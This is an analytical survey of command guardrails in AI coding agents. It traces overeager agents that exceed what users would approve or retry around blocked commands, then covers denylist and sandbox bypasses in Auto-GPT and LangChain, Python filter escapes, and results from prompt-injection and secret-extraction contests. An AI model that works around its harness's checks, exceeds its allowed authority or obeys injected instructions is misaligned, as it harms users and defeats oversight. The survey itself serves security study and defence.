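# Ad hoc guardrails in early AI agent products: how they worked, how they failed, and what containment requires

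## How an agent runs commands, and where a guardrail can sit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a browser. A shell is a program that runs lines of text as commands, so an agent with a shell can do most of what its user can do at the keyboard, including installing software, running tests, and renaming or deleting a thousand files. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, often on a programmer's own machine. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, was an early example.

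A guardrail is any check, weak or strong, meant to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. Early products used light guardrails that moved the agent back to the project folder after a command had left it, compared each command with a list of forbidden ones, or asked the user for permission. Products in late 2026 still use checks derived from these. How well a guardrail works depends a good deal on where it sits between the model's output and the disk, and on how much of the action it can inspect from there.

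### One tool call from start to finish

A language model only produces text, and other software has to turn that text into action. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the name for this software is the harness: the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. With the shell and the operating system added, one tool call goes like this:

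1. The model writes a request. The harness sends it a prompt that holds the user's task, a description of the tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a short structured message. For Codex's shell tool the message has fields for the command, a time limit and the working directory, the folder from which a program resolves relative file names.
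2. The harness checks the request. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness can refuse the command, run it, or show an approval prompt, a question asking the user to permit this one action.
3. The shell interprets the text. It separates combined commands, fills in variables, expands wildcards into file names and starts the programs.
4. The operating system carries out the work. Each program asks it to open files, make network connections or start further programs, and it grants or refuses each request.
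5. The result returns to the model. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls.

A guardrail can sit at most of these points. The weakest is an instruction in the prompt. Codex inserts a message about file permissions, network access and when to ask the user, but the model may not follow it. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions, instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules. A check at the second step can therefore work even when the model ignores its instructions. Developers can also screen results before they return to the model. One mode of Claude Code does this with a probe for prompt injection, and uses a separate classifier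 to check tool calls.

The third step offers no protection. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) models the shell and everything behind it as components that faithfully execute whatever the gate admits. Protection therefore depends heavily on the second step, where the harness can inspect only the text of the command. Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests. The command is short and familiar, and most users would approve it without thinking. But the test files contain code that can open or delete any file the user can, and that code does not appear in the command. Anthropic acknowledges that its own file rules do not apply to a script that opens files itself.

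An agent can also act without using the shell. The sandbox that Codex describes to its model covers only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin writes that tools from outside servers are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails.

### The command carries the user's authority

Programs that an agent starts normally run under the user's own account. The operating system applies that account's permissions whether a person typed the command or a model wrote it. Anthropic's guide states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." For a working programmer, that access can extend beyond the project to saved passwords, the keys for publishing code, a live database and perhaps the backups.

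Some of the damage is reversible. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. The snapshots cover only file changes. According to Anthropic's guide, they can't undo actions on remote databases or deployed services.

The alternative is to give the command less authority. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network a process can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default. But Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a survey for the security firm NCC Group, found the sandbox off by default in the command-line version of Claude Code in May 2026.

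### Mistakes, injected instructions and persistence

A harmful command can come out of the loop for quite different reasons, and it matters which one a guardrail's designers had in mind.

The simplest case is a mistake. For example, the model loses track of which folder it is in and writes a deletion command that would destroy the wrong files. Nothing is trying to get past the guardrail, so the command will probably arrive in its most common form, and a filter that matches that form will catch it. Anthropic says roughly the same of its own rules, which it describes as covering the form of a command that Claude usually produces.

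Prompt injection is harder. It happens when the agent reads something, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction from the user. This can happen because, in the fifth step of the loop, the harness appends the tool result to the same prompt that carries the user's request. Codex labels the messages in its prompt with roles, and Bolin explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have. But weight is a matter of degree, and the model may misjudge it.

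Once an injection succeeds, an outsider chooses the command. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate what the agent proposes and who knows the gating rules in full. The second assumption is reasonable because many projects keep these rules in the same repository as their source code. Such an attacker can avoid the common form of a command and use any unlisted form that has the same effect.

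The remaining source is the model's own persistence in finishing a task. Anthropic uses the term "overeager behaviour" for cases where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it found or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The action looks like ordinary problem-solving, and Anthropic calls it tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to detect.

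The loop makes a model's persistence harder for a filter to handle, because a refusal can become input. If the harness blocks a command and reports the block to the model, the model still has the same task and may well try another way to do it, just as it would after a missing file or a failed download. Designers have some choice about what happens after a refusal. In Claude Code, when the user refuses a command and adds a comment, the comment goes to the model as the reason and the work continues. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, the turn stops.

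So a short list of forbidden commands may be well worth having to guard against mistakes, yet do almost nothing to stop an attacker. Its value against a persistent agent is somewhere in between and depends on how readily the model looks for a workaround. Evidence that a guardrail stopped accidents is only weak evidence that it would stop a persistent agent or an attacker.

### Denylist, allowlist, and approval for the rest

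Most terminal agents now check commands in a similar way, which Chen and Lin call three-list command gating. The harness refuses commands that match an entry or pattern on a denylist, and runs those on an allowlist without approval. All other commands go to an evaluator. This is typically the user, who responds to an approval prompt, but some newer designs use a second language model instead.

The harness checks the denylist first, so when a prohibition and a permission conflict, the prohibition applies, even if the permission is more specific. For example, if an administrator forbids every command of a cloud provider's tool and a programmer on the team allows one harmless command that lists files there, Claude Code will still refuse to list them. If the harness checked permissions first, a careless broad permission would override every specific prohibition it covered.

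Claude Code checks explicit "ask" rules after its deny rules and before its allow rules, so a command that matches an ask rule prompts the user even if an allow rule also matches. OpenAI's Codex gets much the same result by applying the most restrictive matching rule, so "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow".

Anthropic documents a sequence of six checks for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code. The developer's own scripts, called hooks, run first, followed by deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function the developer supplies to decide any call still unresolved. In the permission mode that bypasses approval, the harness runs nearly every call that the earlier checks have let through, including calls it would otherwise ask about because no rule covers them. Protection then depends mostly on the deny rules.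 Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments.

In many agents, the harness recognises a forbidden command by comparing its text with written patterns. The simplest version is a regex filter, which uses a pattern notation called regular expressions. Chen and Lin point out that this kind of matching checks a command's text, but the command's effect on the computer is determined only when it runs. They also observe that a denylist protects only against what its writers thought to include, and they found that most of the lists they examined from real projects were incomplete.

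Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a rule matching command text does not match the same program invoked in a different form, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program." A security boundary is a limit that should hold against an adversary, and the vendor treats a breach of it as a vulnerability to fix. A filter that isn't a security boundary can still reduce accidents. Plaskett reports that before his research, it was hard to tell which attacks vendors regarded as "by design" and which they regarded as crossing a boundary they were responsible for. He considers a sandbox escape a clear case of crossing such a boundary. He also says all coding agents share the risk that an action could run without a request for approval when it should require one.

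### A yardstick from 1972

The distinction between stopping accidents and stopping adversaries is much older than language models. In 1972 a panel working for the United States Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, found that designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, and that "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors." The panel was concerned about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An agent following an injected instruction is in much the same position, because it already has a working account and a shell.

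Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
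- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these tests to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

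A text filter in an agent's harness has similar problems. It checks the command once, before the shell starts, and doesn't check the file operations that follow, so it fails the second requirement at the level where damage occurs. It can also miss entire tool calls if it is placed too late. In Anthropic's six-step sequence, the developer's own function comes last, and Anthropic warns developers that safety checks placed there are "silently bypassed" for calls that an earlier step has approved. Tampering is also a risk because the rules sit in ordinary settings files, and Claude Code lists its own settings folder among the protected paths that need special treatment. Finally, a filter that parses commands properly is hard to keep small, because it must reproduce much of the shell's grammar and grows with every exception.

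Anderson's requirements are more useful for finding a check's weaknesses than for deciding whether to dismiss it, since no coding agent's harness was built for Air Force certification. The requirements also don't specify what the rules should permit, so even a perfect reference monitor would let an agent delete a production database if the agent had permission.

The companion idea is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder hold that every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The principle limits the damage from errors as well as attacks, and for an agent it applies whichever of the three sources produced the command. An agent that is fixing a spelling mistake on a website does not need the user's banking files. By this standard, running it with the full authority of the user's account gives it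 too much privilege, whatever filter rules are added later.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles apply to command lists. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access for authority, which corresponds to Anderson's second requirement. Fail-safe defaults means basing access on permission instead of exclusion. The reason is that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and the user soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, but they write that it would be wrong to claim that a system provides any security if it has only features for preventing mistakes.

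### The precedent of sudo

System administrators had already tried to permit everything except a few dangerous commands. On Unix-like systems, sudo lets a user run commands as another user, often the administrator. Its configuration file sets who may run which commands, and its rules can take the form "all commands except these".

In December 2002 someone reported on sudo's mailing list that such a rule was not working. It was meant to let database administrators do anything under the database account except delete files. Someone replied that exclusions were "fraught with peril" because users were beyond sudo's influence once they had a shell, and that it was better to list everything they needed to do. Manual text that CentOS distributed in 2013 similarly warned that allowing "all but a few" commands "rarely works as intended".

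The 2025 edition of the manual, Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, still includes the warning. It says that excluding commands from a general permission is "generally not effective", because a user can copy a forbidden program under another name or start it from inside an editor. *SUDOERS(5)* describes such restrictions as "advisory at best". A coding agent with a denylist and no approval prompts has nearly the same arrangement, except that it usually starts with a shell, which the database administrators had to open for themselves.

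Listing the permitted commands is the safer approach, but the sudo manual notes that many everyday programs, including editors and mail readers, can start other programs. It describes restricting users to programs that cannot do this as "often unworkable".

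## 2023 and 2024: workspaces, denylists and code filters in the first agents

Auto-GPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop and gave it a web browser, file commands and, if the user allowed it, a shell. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, counted 159,000 stars for Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub, nearly twice as many as for any of the ten other projects they studied. The versions discussed here are no longer current, and the vulnerability database OpenCVE (2024) has listed the product as "AutoGPT Classic" since August 2025.

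### What Auto-GPT shipped with

Auto-GPT gave the agent a workspace, a single folder for its files. According to *Configuration*, a list of settings written after the project was renamed AutoGPT, the program restricted file reading and writing to that folder by default. This was meant to keep a confused agent away from the user's other files. Like Claude Code's file rules, the check did not cover files opened by programs started from the shell.

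Shell commands were off by default. A user who turned them on got a denylist with two entries, sudo and the similar program su. The list could stop an agent from making itself administrator, but not from deleting the user's whole home folder. The user could add entries or switch to an allowlist, which started empty. Another setting disabled whole groups of commands, such as all those that executed code.

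Most of the protection came from user approval. Auto-GPT proposed a command and waited for the user to press a key. "Continuous mode" removed this step. Auto-GPT's *Usage* marked the mode as "NOT recommended" and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The developers evidently expected the user to catch what the other checks missed. In "self-feedback" mode, the model also checked whether its actions fitted its current goals. This might catch a blunder, but it would usually miss an overeager agent's actions, because they fit the agent's goals.

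The strongest protection was Docker, which runs a program in a container, an environment that can reach only the folders on the host computer that the user shares with it. Auto-GPT's set-up guide offered users the option of running the whole agent in a container that shared three folders with the host, for the workspace, data and logs. Users could also run the agent directly on the host, but Auto-GPT still needed Docker to execute Python scripts and disabled that feature without it, "due to security reasons". In both set-ups, the container was supposed to keep code written by the model off the host.

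### Three advisories in July 2023

On 13 July 2023 the project published three advisories for flaws it had fixed in version 0.4.3. Two of them covered ways to bypass the containers.

CVE-2023-37274 affected people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their computer. Auto-GPT executed the model's Python code in a temporary container that should have had no access to files outside the workspace. Before starting the container, however, Auto-GPT saved the code to a file on the host, under a name the model supplied. According to the project's advisory on GitHub, Auto-GPT did not check this name. A file name can point to a parent folder, so the code could be saved outside the workspace and overwrite any Python file there, including Auto-GPT's own main program. The altered program would then run outside the container, with all the user's permissions, the next time the user started Auto-GPT. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274*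 (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10.

The fix was to check the name before writing the file. For users who could not upgrade, the advisory recommended a virtual machine or another environment where damage to files would not matter much.

CVE-2023-37273 affected only people who ran the whole agent in Docker with the configuration file that came with the source code. That file gave the container write access to the entire project folder, including the configuration file itself. Python code running in the container could therefore rewrite the settings Docker would use at the next start and take control of the host. The official instructions gave a different configuration file, which shared only three folders. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) gives the vulnerability a severity of 8.1.

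Auto-GPT's developers responded by making the configuration file and the container's build instructions read-only. The manual version of the fix, given in the project's second GitHub advisory, leaves the rest of the project folder writable. Like a denylist, it protects only what someone had recognised as dangerous, in this case two files.

In both cases the container worked as designed. The harm came later, when a program outside the container trusted a file that the agent could change. Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof extends to the files that configure it and the program that starts it. The same kind of failure recurred in the operating-system sandboxes of 2025 and 2026.

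The remaining advisory, CVE-2023-37275, concerned the approval step. Auto-GPT used colour to distinguish its own system messages from the model's output, and users relied on those messages to decide which commands to allow. Terminals change colour when they receive control codes. OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023) describes how a malicious website could get the model to repeat such codes in the "thinking" that Auto-GPT printed, putting misleading messages on the user's screen. Version 0.4.3 also fixed this.

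The severity was rated only 3.1, since misleading text does no damage until someone acts on it. That score seems too low for a product that depended on user approval. Users can't decide well unless the screen accurately shows what the agent is about to do, and here an outsider could influence what it showed.

### A denylist that compared spellings

Two further advisories in 2024 concerned the lists of shell commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1881 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, version 0.5.0 checked only the first word of a command against the list. Because one line of shell text can contain several commands, a harmful command could pass the check if it came after a harmless one. The flaw affected both allowlists and denylists. The developers fixed it in version 0.5.1.

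Version 0.5.1 had a different problem, CVE-2024-6091, which became public in September 2024. AutoGPT compared the text of each command with the program names on its denylist, but an operating system accepts many spellings of the same path. In OpenCVE's example, the user has blocked a program under both its short name and its full path, but AutoGPT still runs it when the path is spelled another way.

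The missing step was canonicalization, which means converting all equivalent names for a thing to one standard form before comparing them. To canonicalize a program's name, the harness expands it to the full path that the shell would find. It then removes redundant parts, such as a reference to the current folder or a detour into a folder and back out, and follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The harness does the same to the denylist's entries and compares the results. It should then run the program at the path it checked, because the original text might lead somewhere else by the time the shell interprets it.

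Canonicalization would have closed this gap, but not the one the sudo manual warns about, because a renamed copy of a forbidden program has a different canonical path. The method suits a workspace better, because every fully resolved path is either inside the folder or outside it, so the harness doesn't need a list of forbidden paths. If Auto-GPT had resolved the model's file name in 2023 and rejected anything outside the workspace, the code could not have overwritten the main program. Path checks still caused problems in the coding agents of 2025.

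OpenCVE gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, which overstates the danger for users with default settings, because shell commands were disabled by default. Users who enabled them and kept the standard denylist had already permitted nearly every command. Evading that list gave the agent only sudo and su, which normally ask for a password. The flaw mattered more to users who had written a long denylist and turned on continuous mode because they trusted it.

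It is also unclear which release, if any, fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6091* (2024) still listed no solution in May 2026, although it links to a change in the project's code. The description in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-6091*, names version 0.5.1 as vulnerable, but the field for affected versions covers only earlier ones. A scanner that relied on that field would not flag 0.5.1.

### Filters for Python code

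While Auto-GPT ran Python in containers, many other projects ran it directly. Several language model frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for building applications, had parts that answered questions by writing code. For example, a visitor to a website might ask for the average of a column in a spreadsheet. The model would write a short Python program, and the framework would run it on the website's server and return the result. Any visitor could attack the server by asking for different code, without having to plant instructions in a document for the model to read.

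LangChain, a popular framework, had a component of this kind called PALChain. In July, GitLab's advisory *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) reported that an attacker could use it to execute arbitrary code. LangChain's developers issued a fix, but in October OSV's *GHSA-gjjr-63x4-v8cq* (2023) reported that attackers could get around it by having the Python code import other modules. The developers fixed that too. According to Averlon's *CVE-2024-27444*, a later advisory, the filter did not block a number of Python's internal attributes, and attackers could use them to again execute arbitrary code. The two later advisories both have a severity of 9.8.

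Python is particularly hard to filter by name. Its objects link to their types, to related types and to the modules that defined them, and a program can follow these links to a function without using the function's usual name. To block every such route, the filter's developers would have had to know all the routes in the language and in every library the application loaded.

Liu and colleagues looked for such flaws systematically. Their tool, LLMSmith, found the functions in a framework that execute code and traced their callers back to a function that an application developer would use. The researchers then checked by hand whether a user's text could pass through the whole chain to the function that executes code. In eleven frameworks they found 51 chains and 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen let an attacker run code, and the other let an attacker read and write files. The developers confirmed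 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers.

Eleven of the 20 vulnerabilities came from running the model's code without any check. Five came from restrictions that their developers called sandboxes, in PandasAI and Pandas-llm, two libraries for asking questions about tables of data. One allowed attackers to bypass an earlier fix in the LlamaIndex framework through a third-party library. The other three involved loaded files or direct requests to a server.

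PandasAI's developers were more careful than most and restricted the keywords and functions that the model's code could use. But their "sandbox" was a set of rules inside the same Python process as the code, with no operating-system restrictions to back it up, and the researchers escaped through Python's built-in features. PandasAI was also protected by accident, because it embedded each question in a long template of instructions and data. The template drew the model's attention away from a short malicious request, so the model often failed to write the harmful code. Liu and colleagues overcame this with prompts that told the model to disregard its instructions.

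Auto-GPT was the only one of the eleven frameworks in which the researchers found no vulnerability. They tested version 0.4.7, which already included the fixes of July 2023, and they attribute the result to its Docker containers. They also say that starting a separate container for each execution made the program considerably slower, which may help explain why other projects didn't use containers.

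The researchers then tested 51 public web applications. For 24 of these they had source code that used a vulnerable function, and they found the other 27 in app markets and on social media. Some models invented plausible output instead of running code, so the researchers first asked for results that a model can't work out by itself, such as the hash (a numerical fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test, and 16 of them ran the researchers' commands. One more application allowed an attack on its database.

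Seven of the 16 needed only a plain request. Another seven needed a prompt that overrode the model's instructions, and two needed code that evaded a filter. The researchers could gain lasting control of 14 servers and become administrator on four of them.

The attacks succeeded on 17 of 51 applications. Of the other 34, thirteen malfunctioned and ten could not run code at all. Liu and colleagues identified deliberate protection of code execution in only two, which ran the model's Python in the visitor's own browser, where it could not touch the server. They had picked applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so their results don't show how common the vulnerability is among language-model applications in general.

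### What the projects changed

Developers of eight frameworks replied to the researchers within a day or two, though patches often took much longer. Over the following years, several projects stopped relying on filters alone, though their approaches differed.

LangChain distributed the risky components in a separate package for experimental code, and its introduction to the package warned that parts of it could be dangerous outside a sandbox. A 2024 change to the package by Yurtsev, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, required application developers to switch on an option for "dangerous code" before certain agents would run. LangChain's *create_pandas_dataframe_agent* also tells developers that they need "a specially sandboxed environment".

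This left the decision to people who build on LangChain, who can get it wrong. The developers of Langflow, a tool for assembling such applications, hard-coded the option to be on in one of their components, so people who used the component never saw the warning the option was meant to provide. OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* describes how an attacker could once again run commands on the server through prompt injection.

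PandasAI's developers turned to containers. In their later documentation, *Privacy & Security*, they warn that malicious users may manipulate the model, and they offer a sandbox for production use. But according to *Submit #778270*, a report that an outside researcher sent to the vulnerability database VulDB, version 3 removed the old code checks and left the Docker sandbox off by default. If so, a developer who kept the default settings had less protection than before.

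Langroid, another framework in the LLMSmith study, kept a filter but used an allowlist instead of a denylist. Langroid's *code injection protection* describes a check, on by default, that parses each expression, permits only listed operations on the user's table of data, and limits how deeply operations can nest. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. It is feasible because questions about a table need only a small part of Python, far less than a coding agent needs.

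Code injection remained common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that it was the most frequent type of weakness in GitHub's advisories for open-source systems that use language models, with 24 cases. The early guardrails also remained in use. In December 2025, the agent framework AG2 (2025) still protected its shell tool with text patterns, command lists and a restriction to one folder.

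## 2024 to 2026: what capture-the-flag contests showed about filters

The advisories on Auto-GPT and LangChain each describe a way past a guardrail that somebody happened to find, but they give little idea of how long a guardrail lasts when many people attack it at once. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which attackers try to obtain a protected secret called the "flag", are a better source for that. The defenders finish their guardrail before the attack begins, and the attackers can then study it, fail, and try something else. A vendor that ships a filter is in much the same position as the defenders, because the filter stays the same until the next update and anyone can experiment with it in the meantime.

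### A six-character secret

In the 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, defenders had the unusually simple job of keeping a model from revealing a random string of six letters and digits. The string was in the model's system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation, and attackers had to extract it by chatting with the model (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long superseded.

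A defence could have up to three parts, each no longer than 512 characters:

- extra text in the system prompt, such as an order to refuse questions about the secret;
- a Python filter, a small program that received the conversation, the model's reply and the secret itself, and could alter the reply before the attacker saw it;
- a model-based filter, which asked a language model to check or rewrite the reply.

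A model that refuses every request will never leak a secret, so the organisers also tested whether each defended model could still answer ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences that teams submitted.

Attackers could practise as much as they liked on copies with other secrets. In the scored stage the secret stayed fixed and a team had ten guesses at it. Leaving aside some adjustments for the opening days, a team that found the secret scored

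(max(0, 1050 − 50*n*) + *b*) × 0.85^*k*

where *n* is the number of scored conversations the team had opened with that defence, *b* is a bonus of 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams to succeed, and *k* is the number of teams that had broken the defence so far. If a team was the first to succeed, after three conversations, and one other team followed, it got about 795 points. The formula rewarded attackers for rehearsing well and for breaking defences that few others could. The prize for defenders went to the teams whose defences the fewest attackers had broken.

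Of the 163 registered teams, 65 took part in the attack and 35 extracted at least one secret. The attacking teams held 137,063 conversations, and 5,461 of these (4%) led to a correct guess. They broke all 44 defences at least once.

Unlike a command filter, the Python filters could be given the exact string to block. All three prize-winning defences searched replies for the secret and some altered versions of it, and planted false secrets as decoys. Attackers got past them by having the model express the secret in a form that the filter's author had not foreseen. AutoGPT's denylist had a similar weakness with equivalent paths, but its developers could have reduced every path to one standard form. No such form exists for everything a language model might write. The reliable fix would have been to keep the secret out of the model's reach, but the contest rules did not allow it.

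Some filters helped the attackers, because the model's replies could differ when the output contained the true secret. A few teams used this difference to confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful conversations, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. This is a problem for any filter that judges messages one at a time.

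One of the winning teams noticed that GPT-3.5 was better than Llama 2 at following an instruction to keep the secret, yet six of the seven best defences used Llama 2. The team thought this was because an attacker who got past GPT-3.5's instruction could also get it to disguise the secret in complicated ways, while Llama 2 could usually make only slight changes that a filter could catch. If that is right, output filters may get harder to write as models improve.

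### An email assistant with several defences

The SaTML models could only produce text, but the simulated email assistant in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which ran from December 2024 to April 2025, could also send messages. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts in two phases. Each attempt was one email to the assistant's user. It succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the model sent a message the user had never asked for, with the required recipient and content. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they learned which of these steps had worked.

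Participants knew how the defences worked, but not every detail. Spotlighting marks the text of incoming emails so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's text classifier. TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that reading the emails has changed its task. The fourth defence, an "LLM judge", uses a language model to judge whether an email contains an injection. Some levels used all four together.

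In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded from start to finish. The detectors flagged about 21,400 of the roughly 24,400 submissions that produced exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. Emails that escaped detection were also much less likely to make the model act.

The defences differed considerably in strength. The middle column below gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded against GPT-4o-mini at the level where the attack also had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email. The last column gives the average number of failed submissions before a team's first success, across all levels and both of the contest's models.

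| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not given |

Results varied widely between teams around these averages, but the ranking makes sense. Real work emails are full of instructions, so a classifier that looks only at the text has trouble telling a colleague's request from an attack. A judge that considers the context does better but costs more per email. Some of the classifiers that later replaced approval prompts in coding agents work in a similar way.

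For the second phase, the organisers improved nearly everything and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their close paraphrases. No submission beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This was the defenders' best result in any of these contests, and it came from combining several different kinds of checks. The changes were all made at the same time, so it's impossible to say which mattered most. The test was also limited to an assistant with only one tool to misuse.

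The attackers had also adapted. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the original text classifier on attacks that had triggered the tool, it caught 60% of those from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second. A prize-winner quoted in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) says one team switched to other methods because an LLM judge would detect its usual one.

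### 1.8 million attacks on agents with tools

A larger contest in March and April 2025 covered many more tools and tasks. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for their developers, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. They made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. By Gray Swan's own count, attacks succeeded against individual models at rates from 1.47% to 6.49%.

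Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this contest added no external defences. Its results therefore show how often the models themselves failed to resist attacks, and a filter has to make up for those failures.

Participants could attack an agent directly, as its user, or indirectly, through prompt injection. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, against 5.7% for direct ones. (These averages can't be compared with the 3.4% above, which is successes divided by attempts.) Indirect attacks are more worrying for a coding agent because it reads files and web pages that strangers have written.

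Many attacks written for one model also worked on another. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share at 15% to 50%. Attacks that had beaten a robust model tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on whichever model is cheapest to test, and switching models may not protect a company from an attack that worked before.

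The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one try per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks. With ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays a stored collection of attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, and most developers of defences have relied on it, but a defence can do well by recognising the particular attacks in the collection. In an adaptive test, the attacker can learn how the defence works and change the attack accordingly.

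In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to propose a better one. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

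| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checks that rely on something hidden | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

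The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original test where they could. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, which is users trying to get forbidden answers out of a model. But the gap is very large in almost every row. For example, the fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time.

On a selected subset of tasks and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automated search.

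These results seem to conflict with LLMail-Inject, where the combined defences held out. Part of the explanation is probably that the automated attacks on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close, while participants in LLMail-Inject learned only whether each step had worked. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A filter that forces an attacker to make 500 attempts instead of 90 may still be worth having, particularly if someone notices the attack before it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

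A near-zero attack success rate on a vendor's own fixed test shows that the product resists the attacks in that test, but it may show little else. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta's researchers trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time on a standard fixed test. The rate was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from their contest, although nobody had tailored those attacks to the model. It reached 96% when Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the rate was at most 0.2% on several standard tests and about 23% on the contest's attacks.

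So anyone reading such a score needs to know who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers knew about the defence, and how many times they could try. As Nasr and colleagues put it, even a good result against adaptive attacks can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Did success rates fall in 2026?

Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, this time only for indirect attacks, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. The success rate was 3.2%, almost the same as in the spring of 2025.

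The similarity means little, however. In most scenarios an attack now also had to keep the agent's final answer from showing the user that anything was wrong, which made success harder. The models and tasks were different too.

Models varied widely in how well they resisted attack. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main contest, they succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Dziemian and colleagues found that general ability, as measured by a hard science test, was only weakly linked to resistance, and they think the developer's training methods matter more. Attackers succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents with other kinds of tools (4.8%).

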